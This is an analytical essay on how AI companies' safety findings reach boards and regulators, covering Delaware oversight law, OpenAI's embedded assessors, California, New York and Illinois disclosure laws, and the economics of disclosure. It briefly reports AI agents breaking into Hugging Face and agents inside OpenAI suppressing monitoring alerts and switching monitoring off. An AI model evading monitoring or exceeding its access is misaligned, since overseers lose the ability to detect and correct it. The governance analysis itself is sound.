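A company's board usually has the most power to stop a launch of anyone who receives its safety assessments, and the least direct knowledge of the model. In 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, but the company's leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. If the committee hears only from the executives who want to launch, it has no separate reporting line. It would also need to hear from the testers, at least when they disagree with the leadership.

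Critics also question how separate the nonprofit foundation's board is from that of OpenAI, the company it controls. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign against the company's governance, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who has held the most relevant position, chair of the safety committee, since 2024. Not For Private Gain argued in September that the nonprofit may lack the staff and access to oversee the company properly, but conceded that much of the relevant information is not public.

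Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not belong to the same household or family as anyone who works there. The reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

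The reviews have been slow compared with the pace of releases. METR, which tests AI systems and studies their risks, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. It published the reviews on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven weeks after the report. On 22 September, before either review appeared, METR published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

### What Delaware law expects of directors

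OpenAI's main company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors have a legal duty to oversee them. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting on the company's central risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about contaminated ice cream, the court stressed that Blue Bell sold little besides ice cream, which made food safety critical to its survival. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and its minutes did not record the bad test results that managers had received. The company pointed out that it had followed food regulations and that managers gave the board general reports on operations, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for a board-level reporting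 system.

A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that internal complaints reached management but not the board. The directors had treated the first crash mainly as a problem for the company's reputation. The judge let the case proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In the settlement, Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience and an ombudsperson for employees who did certification work.

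In a 2023 case about McDonald's, another judge held that senior officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility, which includes passing serious warnings upward. If the same principle applied to Larkfield, a head of products who deliberately kept the tester's result from Garrow could face legal trouble as well as Garrow's disapproval.

Safety is probably as central to a frontier AI developer as it is to an aircraft manufacturer, so a board with no system for hearing about it would be taking a legal risk. But the duty is easy to satisfy on paper, and a careless or unwise decision does not amount to bad faith. In 2022, a court dismissed a similar claim over SolarWinds, a company whose software hackers had used to get into its customers' networks. SolarWinds had a committee responsible for cybersecurity, though it had not reported to the full board on cybersecurity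 for more than two years. The judge noted that successful claims had generally involved companies that broke the law, while SolarWinds was the victim of a crime. Many AI safety tests are voluntary, so a board that failed to hear about them could also argue that the company had broken no law.

The duty also allows directors to approve the launch after hearing a warning. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company, and a hospital that lost its network to Plover would have to bring a different claim. The cases give directors a reason to set up a separate reporting line, but much less guidance on what should happen when a warning arrives.

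### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outsiders have an advantage because their careers don't depend on the launch, although their income might. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, the four evaluators inside the company will concentrate on alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Does OpenAI pay it? | Who gets the findings |
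|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Yes | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and fix faults | Yes | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is under discussion | No, though it may accept computing credits | The public, after OpenAI removes confidential material |
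| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | No, though it may accept computing credits | The public, except for results about models that only OpenAI uses |

None of the four is reported to have the power to stop a launch. The most important recipient may be the board's safety committee. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), the committee will have access to the full reports and can talk to the assessors directly. This gives the committee a separate reporting line that it would otherwise lack, though only on the subjects they cover. It is unclear whether the committee has to read the reports before a launch, or whether a launch would wait for them.

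The public will see less. The most detailed terms are those agreed with Apollo, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sets out in his newsletter, thezvi. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material limits its conclusions.

Another rule covers what employees tell the assessors. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that OpenAI skipped a test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can publish the fact that it declined. This protects OpenAI from rumours without letting it suppress a claim completely, though readers may not learn what the claim was.

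These terms improve on those of some earlier work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account. METR disclosed this requirement, so readers could take it into account.

### Does the access match Altman's promise?

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Critics think the November agreements fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's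 team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. He has his own dispute with OpenAI, but the terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI concedes that METR's study covers less than METR proposed in October. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo also thinks a fully independent assessment requires the same access as an employee, including to records a developer might prefer to hide.

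OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Some limits are reasonable, since OpenAI's training methods are valuable and ordinary employees can't see everything either. The restriction on conversations is harder to defend, because an employee who wants to report that a manager softened a finding will not want OpenAI to know about the meeting in advance.

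Time is another constraint. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first study lasts six weeks. Mother Jones notes that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, whose output one researcher described as often wrong or overconfident. Short visits can still find problems if the question is narrow. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week test at OpenAI, which METR published in October, also found weaknesses.

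Those exercises tested how well the companies' safeguards worked. As thezvi points out, none of the four new studies is mainly about whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They therefore would not necessarily reveal that a finding had failed to reach Altman. Transluce may come closest, because it and OpenAI plan a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which OpenAI would provide information on how test results influence release decisions.

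## Laws that compel disclosure and their effect on testing

OpenAI invited the assessors who work inside it, and they see what it has agreed to show them, but several laws now oblige AI companies to disclose parts of their safety assessments. These laws may help unwelcome findings reach the executive who approves a launch. They may also give companies a reason to test less, since nobody can make a company disclose a result it doesn't have.

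Disclosure can go upward, to a company's officers and directors, or outward, to a regulator or the public. Larkfield's tester discloses upward when she tells Garrow, the chief executive, that 31 of her 100 split requests got past Plover's filter. Larkfield discloses outward when it publishes that number in the system card. Most of the new rules concern outward disclosure, but they can still change what Garrow hears.

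### How outward disclosure can push a finding upward

Suppose the law requires Larkfield to publish a summary of its assessment with each launch and penalises misleading statements. The lawyer who checks the summary asks the safety team whether anything is missing, and the tester mentions her 31 successes. The product manager, who could previously keep that result back by doing nothing, now has to persuade the lawyer to leave it out of a public document. The lawyer will probably take the question to Garrow, who would rather learn of the result from his own staff than from a journalist.

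Publication also lets the tester check what happened to her finding. If she reads in the summary that the filter withstood every attack the team tried, she knows somebody left her result out and can ask whether Garrow ever saw it.

This can fail if a compliance department writes and files the summary without Garrow reading it or the assessment. The lawyer might also ask his question only two days before the launch, when rewording the summary is much easier than postponing the launch. Disclosure to outsiders is therefore most likely to inform an executive if he has to approve the document himself and the company has to prepare it early.

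### California's SB 53

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The law covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of the important duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

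The act concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

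Large developers have four duties that affect the path of an assessment.

- They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must then comply with it.
- By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
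- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- They must let safety staff report concerns anonymously, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

The duty to review assessments is weaker than it sounds because the law doesn't specify who must do the reviewing. A company could give the task to a committee of product managers and comply without the chief executive reading any of the assessments. The main change is that a developer must now follow its published procedure, which was previously voluntary. If Larkfield's framework assigns the review to Garrow, for example, Larkfield breaks the law when he doesn't do it.

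Only the rule on staff concerns expressly requires information to reach the company's leaders. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, which includes Larkfield's tester but probably not a salesperson who overhears her. The tester can report a specific and substantial danger even if nobody has broken a rule. This goes further than Anthropic's channel, which is for suspected breaches of its policy. If she accuses Garrow of wrongdoing, Larkfield need not share the report with him, but must share it with the other officers and directors.

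However, this rule covers only catastrophic dangers, with a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A tester who found that a model could help an attacker break into one hospital might not be able to rely on it. The reports could also reach directors only after the launch, like Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board.

The act would make it harder for a company to use a model's label to justify releasing it without a published assessment, as happened with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Whether a model counts as "frontier" now depends on the computing used to train it, including later fine-tuning, rather than the developer's opinion. Calling a model "experimental" might still work, because the act doesn't treat a release as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that gives an unfinished model to a million people and asks for feedback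 could try that argument, though it would be hard to defend.

### Which incidents a company must report

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, and includes harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises and loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

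As far as is publicly known, the agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had a duty to report the break-in only if it met the test for deception. Lawyers could argue about every part of that test. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That episode seems closer to the statute's wording, but OpenAI would still be the first to judge whether it had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

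### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and again in amended form in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of California's law, including the duty to review assessments as part of the deployment decision. Its requirements for the framework are slightly stricter. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it to describe how the company "approaches" them. Developers must send summaries of internal risk to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and need the office's agreement to send them on a different schedule.

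California requires companies to share staff concerns with officers and directors every quarter, but New York's transparency and reporting rules include no similar requirement. New York's law therefore relies almost entirely on disclosure outside the company to get findings to the company's leaders.

Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as following the same template but adding a compulsory independent audit and stronger rules on internal whistleblowing. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the duties start in 2028. The yearly audit is among them. California and New York have no comparable requirement (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

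The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars audit fees that depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The audit report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how the company chooses and "empowers" the senior people responsible for them.

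That phrase could make the audit requirement the most useful American rule for upward disclosure, but the law leaves a lot to the auditor. To check whether Garrow was really empowered to manage the risk, an auditor might ask what information he had received before the last three launches, or might only confirm that his job description mentioned safety. The first reports are unlikely before 2028.

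| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Framework must cover review of assessments in deployment decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 in the engrossed bill |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | To the Office of Emergency Services | To an office in the Department of Financial Services | To the state's emergency management agency |
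| Staff concerns go to officers and directors | Every quarter | Not in its transparency or reporting rules | Every quarter in the engrossed bill |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three acts lets a state block a launch because of what an assessment found. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, so a hospital harmed by Plover would have to rely on another law.

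### The EU code and the White House accord

California mainly makes companies disclose to the public, whereas the European Union's AI Act makes them disclose directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. A company can show that it complies by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign still has to meet the act's requirements in some other way.

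The chapter on safety applies to the most capable models, which the act calls models with systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, normally counts as one. Before putting such a model on the European market, a signatory must write a Model Report and give it to the Commission's AI Office. The report must include:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin;
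- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision;
- the results of the company's tests and reports from any independent evaluators.

The code's requirement to describe the decision is unusual and valuable. Larkfield could comply with SB 53 by publishing a summary of its assessment without saying how Garrow used it. Under the code, the company has to explain to a regulator how the decision came about, and it would be awkward to admit that the chief executive never saw the result on split requests. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it promptly sends an interim version containing its reasons for proceeding, so it can't leave those reasons until after the launch.

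The code also deals with upward disclosure directly. Signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. A company can meet this commitment by giving four jobs to suitable people:

1. oversight of the risk, for example to a committee of the board;
2. ownership of the risk, to executives who manage it;
3. support and monitoring, to at least one executive who isn't also in charge of the research or products that create the risk;
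4. assurance that the system works, for example to a head of internal audit who reports to the board.

Larkfield's product manager could not take the third job. These roles don't guarantee that the people in them will pass on a particular finding, but an investigator would at least know whom to ask. The main gap is internal use. The EU's AI Act mostly covers models on the market, so a model that only Larkfield's staff use may fall outside it, even though California law would require a summary of the model's risks.

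The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, also covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NPR describes it as nonbinding, so a company that ignored it would embarrass itself but would not break any law.

### What companies may redact

A full public assessment of a dangerous model could help attackers. All three state laws let a company redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

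Larkfield could reasonably publish that 31 of 100 split requests succeeded and redact the instructions for splitting them. It would have a weaker case for redacting the number. If it did, a reader might see only "results withheld for reasons of cybersecurity" and could not tell whether the figure was 31 or 1. Larkfield must keep the original, so an investigator could find out later, but somebody would first have to suspect that the redaction was improper.

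The summaries of internal risk are confidential from the start, and the state laws exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. This should make companies more willing to be frank in them, but it also means that journalists and the company's own testers can't check them. If the summaries were public, the testers could notice when a finding was missing.

The EU code comes closest to separating what the regulator sees from what the public sees. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and the public gets at most a summary. These redaction rules do not justify removing a finding from the version a company gives its own executives.

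### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by late November 2026. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in effect, and the Commission had held its powers for less than four months, so a European fine that soon would have been surprising.

The best-known accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. Its framework called for special safeguards at that risk level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the group argued that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safety report published with the model had clarified the intended, narrower meaning.

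OpenAI may have been right about what it meant, but the dispute shows a problem with a law that makes companies obey rules they write themselves. Precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so a cautious lawyer will prefer a vague framework. A vague framework also gives staff less help in working out which findings need to go to whom.

California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the lawsuit does not directly test SB 53 either. The state may have chosen those claims because the only remedy it can seek under SB 53 is a fine. According to the Associated Press, the state complains that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. If so, ten months of compulsory reporting had not given the attorney general complete information. The summaries of internal risk go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must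 limit access to staff who need to see them, so his lawyers may never have read them.

California also has a financial interest in the industry it regulates. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Judging by the lawsuit, this interest has not prevented enforcement, but it might make officials slower to pursue a late report or a doubtful redaction.

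### Why silence can count as bad news

Economists have long asked whether disclosure laws are necessary, because a company with good results already has an incentive to publish them. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions even companies with mediocre results will publish.

Suppose four companies sell models like Plover, with filters that stop 95, 85, 75 and 65 per cent of harmful requests. Each company knows its own figure, but customers know only the four possible values. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average of 80 per cent for all four. The companies at 95 and 85 per cent would look better by publishing, so they do. Customers now assume an average of 70 per cent for the two silent companies, so the one at 75 per cent publishes too. Only the company at 65 per cent remains silent, and customers can infer its figure.

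The argument holds only if publishing costs little, the company can't lie, and customers know that it has a result, notice when it doesn't publish, and draw the right conclusion. People often fail to do so. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) studied films that studios released without showing them to critics first, which is usually a sign of a bad film. These films earned 10 to 30 per cent more than similar films that critics had reviewed in advance, so many cinemagoers apparently didn't recognise the sign. In a laboratory experiment, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) also found that people were too trusting when somebody withheld a number from them.

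AI customers face a harder problem than cinemagoers because they have no obvious way to notice that a test is missing from a system card. If the card doesn't mention how the company's filter handles split requests, the company may have tested this and disliked the result, or nobody may have thought to test it.

### How compulsory disclosure can deter testing

The companies in the example already had their results. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite (1985) asked what happens when a company can choose whether to test.

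When disclosure is voluntary, customers can't distinguish a seller who hasn't tested from one who is hiding a bad result. They are suspicious of both, which gives sellers a reason to test and publish. When the law compels sellers to disclose any result they have, customers who expect them to obey will assume that a silent seller hasn't tested. Sellers then have less reason to test, so a law intended to inform customers can leave both customers and sellers knowing less.

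Steven Shavell (1994) examined a similar choice and was less worried by it. If disclosure is voluntary, a seller who learns something good about a product can raise the price, and one who learns something bad can keep quiet, so sellers may spend too much on investigating. A duty to disclose reduces the reward for investigating, and Shavell argued that sellers should have this duty. But in his model the product's quality affects the buyer, and the price reflects what both sides know. A hospital that loses its network to one of Plover's users may never have bought Plover. Larkfield's price would not reflect the hospital's loss, so Larkfield could easily test too little.

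A small calculation shows the incentive. A launch is worth 100 to a company. The model has a 30 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and launching with an undetected flaw costs the company 50. A test costs 2 and always finds the flaw, and a repair costs 10. If the company has to disclose the flaw, the resulting delay costs it a further 60.

| What the company does | Calculation | Expected value |
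|---|---|---|
| Launches without testing | 100 − 0.3 × 50 | 85 |
| Tests privately and repairs any flaw | 100 − 2 − 0.3 × 10 | 95 |
| Tests, discloses any flaw and repairs it | 100 − 2 − 0.3 × (10 + 60) | 77 |

Without a disclosure law, the company tests, because it gains 95 by testing and 85 by launching untested. If a law requires it to disclose only the results it already has, testing brings in just 77, so the company launches untested. It would do so even if the test were free, because under this law it loses 70 from a flaw it finds and 50 from a flaw it misses. If the law also requires the test, the company tests, discloses and still launches, because it gains 77 by launching and nothing by not launching.

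The effect on other people can be much larger. Suppose a missed flaw also does 200 of damage to outsiders. Launching without a test is then worth 85 − 0.3 × 200, or 25, to everyone combined. If the delay is a net loss rather than a transfer to a competitor, compulsory testing with disclosure is worth 77. A disclosure law that led the company to stop testing privately and not test at all would reduce the total from 95 to 25.

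Private testing looks best in these figures only because the company has reason to repair what it finds. If the repair cost 80 instead of 10, a company that found the flaw in private would do better to launch anyway and accept its own loss of 50, while outsiders would still lose 200. In that case, nobody would insist on a repair unless someone outside the company knew about the flaw, which is a reason to require disclosure despite its drawbacks.

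### What the example assumes

The 60 for delay is the most important figure. If disclosure caused a loss of less than about 33, the company would keep testing voluntarily. The state laws don't impose any delay, since a company can publish its report on the day of the launch and doesn't need anyone's permission to proceed. The loss would have to come from nervous customers, lawsuits, bad publicity or a regulator's questions. It may be quite small for a flaw that the company has already repaired, because the company can report in its system card that it found and fixed the problem.

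How much Larkfield loses by disclosing its flaws also depends partly on its competitors. If only Larkfield has to publish, customers may go to a rival whose flaws are just as bad but secret. Larkfield loses less if the rival has to publish too, which may help explain why a company would want such a law. Fortune reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further. An expert told the magazine that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI could want both this protection and equal disclosure by its rivals.

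The example also leaves out the objections that customers, insurers and employees might raise if the company doesn't test. The company gains only 8 by avoiding the test, so it would resume testing if customers' distrust of an untested model cost it more than that. Large AI companies also have other reasons to test, such as finding out whether their product works, so they are more likely to drop a single awkward test than to stop testing altogether.

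The least realistic assumption is that the test is perfect. Suppose instead that the company can choose the share *d* of flaws that its test finds. With compulsory disclosure, the launch is then worth 83 − 6*d*. A test that finds every flaw leaves the company with 77, one that finds half leaves 80, and one that finds none leaves 83. If the law requires only "a test", the company will be tempted to run the weakest one that the law accepts. Larkfield might try 100 simple requests in English, find no flaws and honestly publish the reassuring result.

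### Evidence from other industries

Tests that companies decided not to run are hard to count, so there is little direct evidence on how often disclosure laws deter testing. Other industries offer better evidence on what happens when the law requires companies to test as well as disclose, and when it requires only disclosure.

American rules on lead paint resemble the law in the example. Since 1996, people who sell or let most homes built before 1978 have had to disclose any lead paint they know about and hand over any test reports. They don't have to test, so a landlord who never does can truthfully declare that he doesn't know of any lead, while one who tests and finds it must tell every future tenant. Home buyers who want to know can pay for their own inspection, and normally get ten days to arrange it, but Plover's victims have no such opportunity.

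Chemical companies in the United States must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they learn that a substance may pose a substantial risk. For decades the agency had difficulty ordering tests because it first needed evidence of a possible risk, which the tests themselves would often have provided. NASA's engineers faced much the same problem when they asked for photographs of Columbia's wing. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests.

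A company that has tested a substance may still fail to disclose the results. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, a record penalty for the EPA at the time, to settle the agency's claims that it had failed to report information about PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon. The information included a finding from 1981, 24 years before the settlement, that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus.

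Drinking water is a more encouraging example. Utilities already had to test their water when a rule in the late 1990s required them to report the results to customers. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied Massachusetts, where larger utilities had to post the reports to every household. These utilities reduced their violations by 30 to 44 per cent. They could not stop testing to avoid bad publicity, so the easiest way to avoid it was to supply cleaner water. Utilities could still choose when and where to take samples, which may account for some of the improvement.

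The government does the testing in restaurants. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) reported higher inspection scores and 20 per cent fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) later reanalysed the data and attributed the apparent fall in illness to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures, so it is hard to be confident that the grades made anyone healthier. The higher scores might also have come from inspectors marking more generously.

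Disclosure can also change what people choose to do. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite (2003) found that hospitals then operated on healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. Just as a surgeon can lower a published death rate by avoiding difficult cases, Larkfield could improve its published results by avoiding difficult tests.

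Drug companies can't avoid disclosure by not testing, because they must run trials before they can sell a new medicine. Since 2007 American law has required them and other trial sponsors to report the results of many trials, usually within a year. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41 per cent had reported on time, and 64 per cent had reported at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the authorities had not imposed any, so a company could expect to miss the deadline without penalty.

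### Whether the AI laws require the tests

SB 53 partly avoids the problem in the worked example. A large developer has to explain in its framework how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and the law requires it to follow that framework. Once Larkfield has promised in its framework to test every model against split requests, it can't legally drop the test out of fear of the result. It could rewrite the framework, but it would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

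However, Larkfield decides what to promise. If it expects an awkward result, it can leave split requests out of the framework from the start, and the tester has no legal standard to cite in objecting. New York and Illinois take the same approach. Illinois's auditors can check whether Larkfield ran the tests it promised, but they judge only compliance, and a company with a weak framework can still fully comply.

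The EU code is stricter, because it requires signatories to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods. Signatories send the detailed results to a regulator, the AI Office, instead of publishing them, which should make disclosure less expensive. In the example, if confidential disclosure cost 20 instead of 60, the company would be left with 89 and would choose to test even without an order. The AI Office needs staff who can recognise a weak test, and it has to compete with the companies to hire them.

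Whether a company obeys a duty to test also depends on the penalty. In the example, the company gains 8 by skipping the test, so it will obey only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds 8. If each unit is $1 million and the state catches half of all offenders, the penalty would have to exceed $16 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a company with turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.
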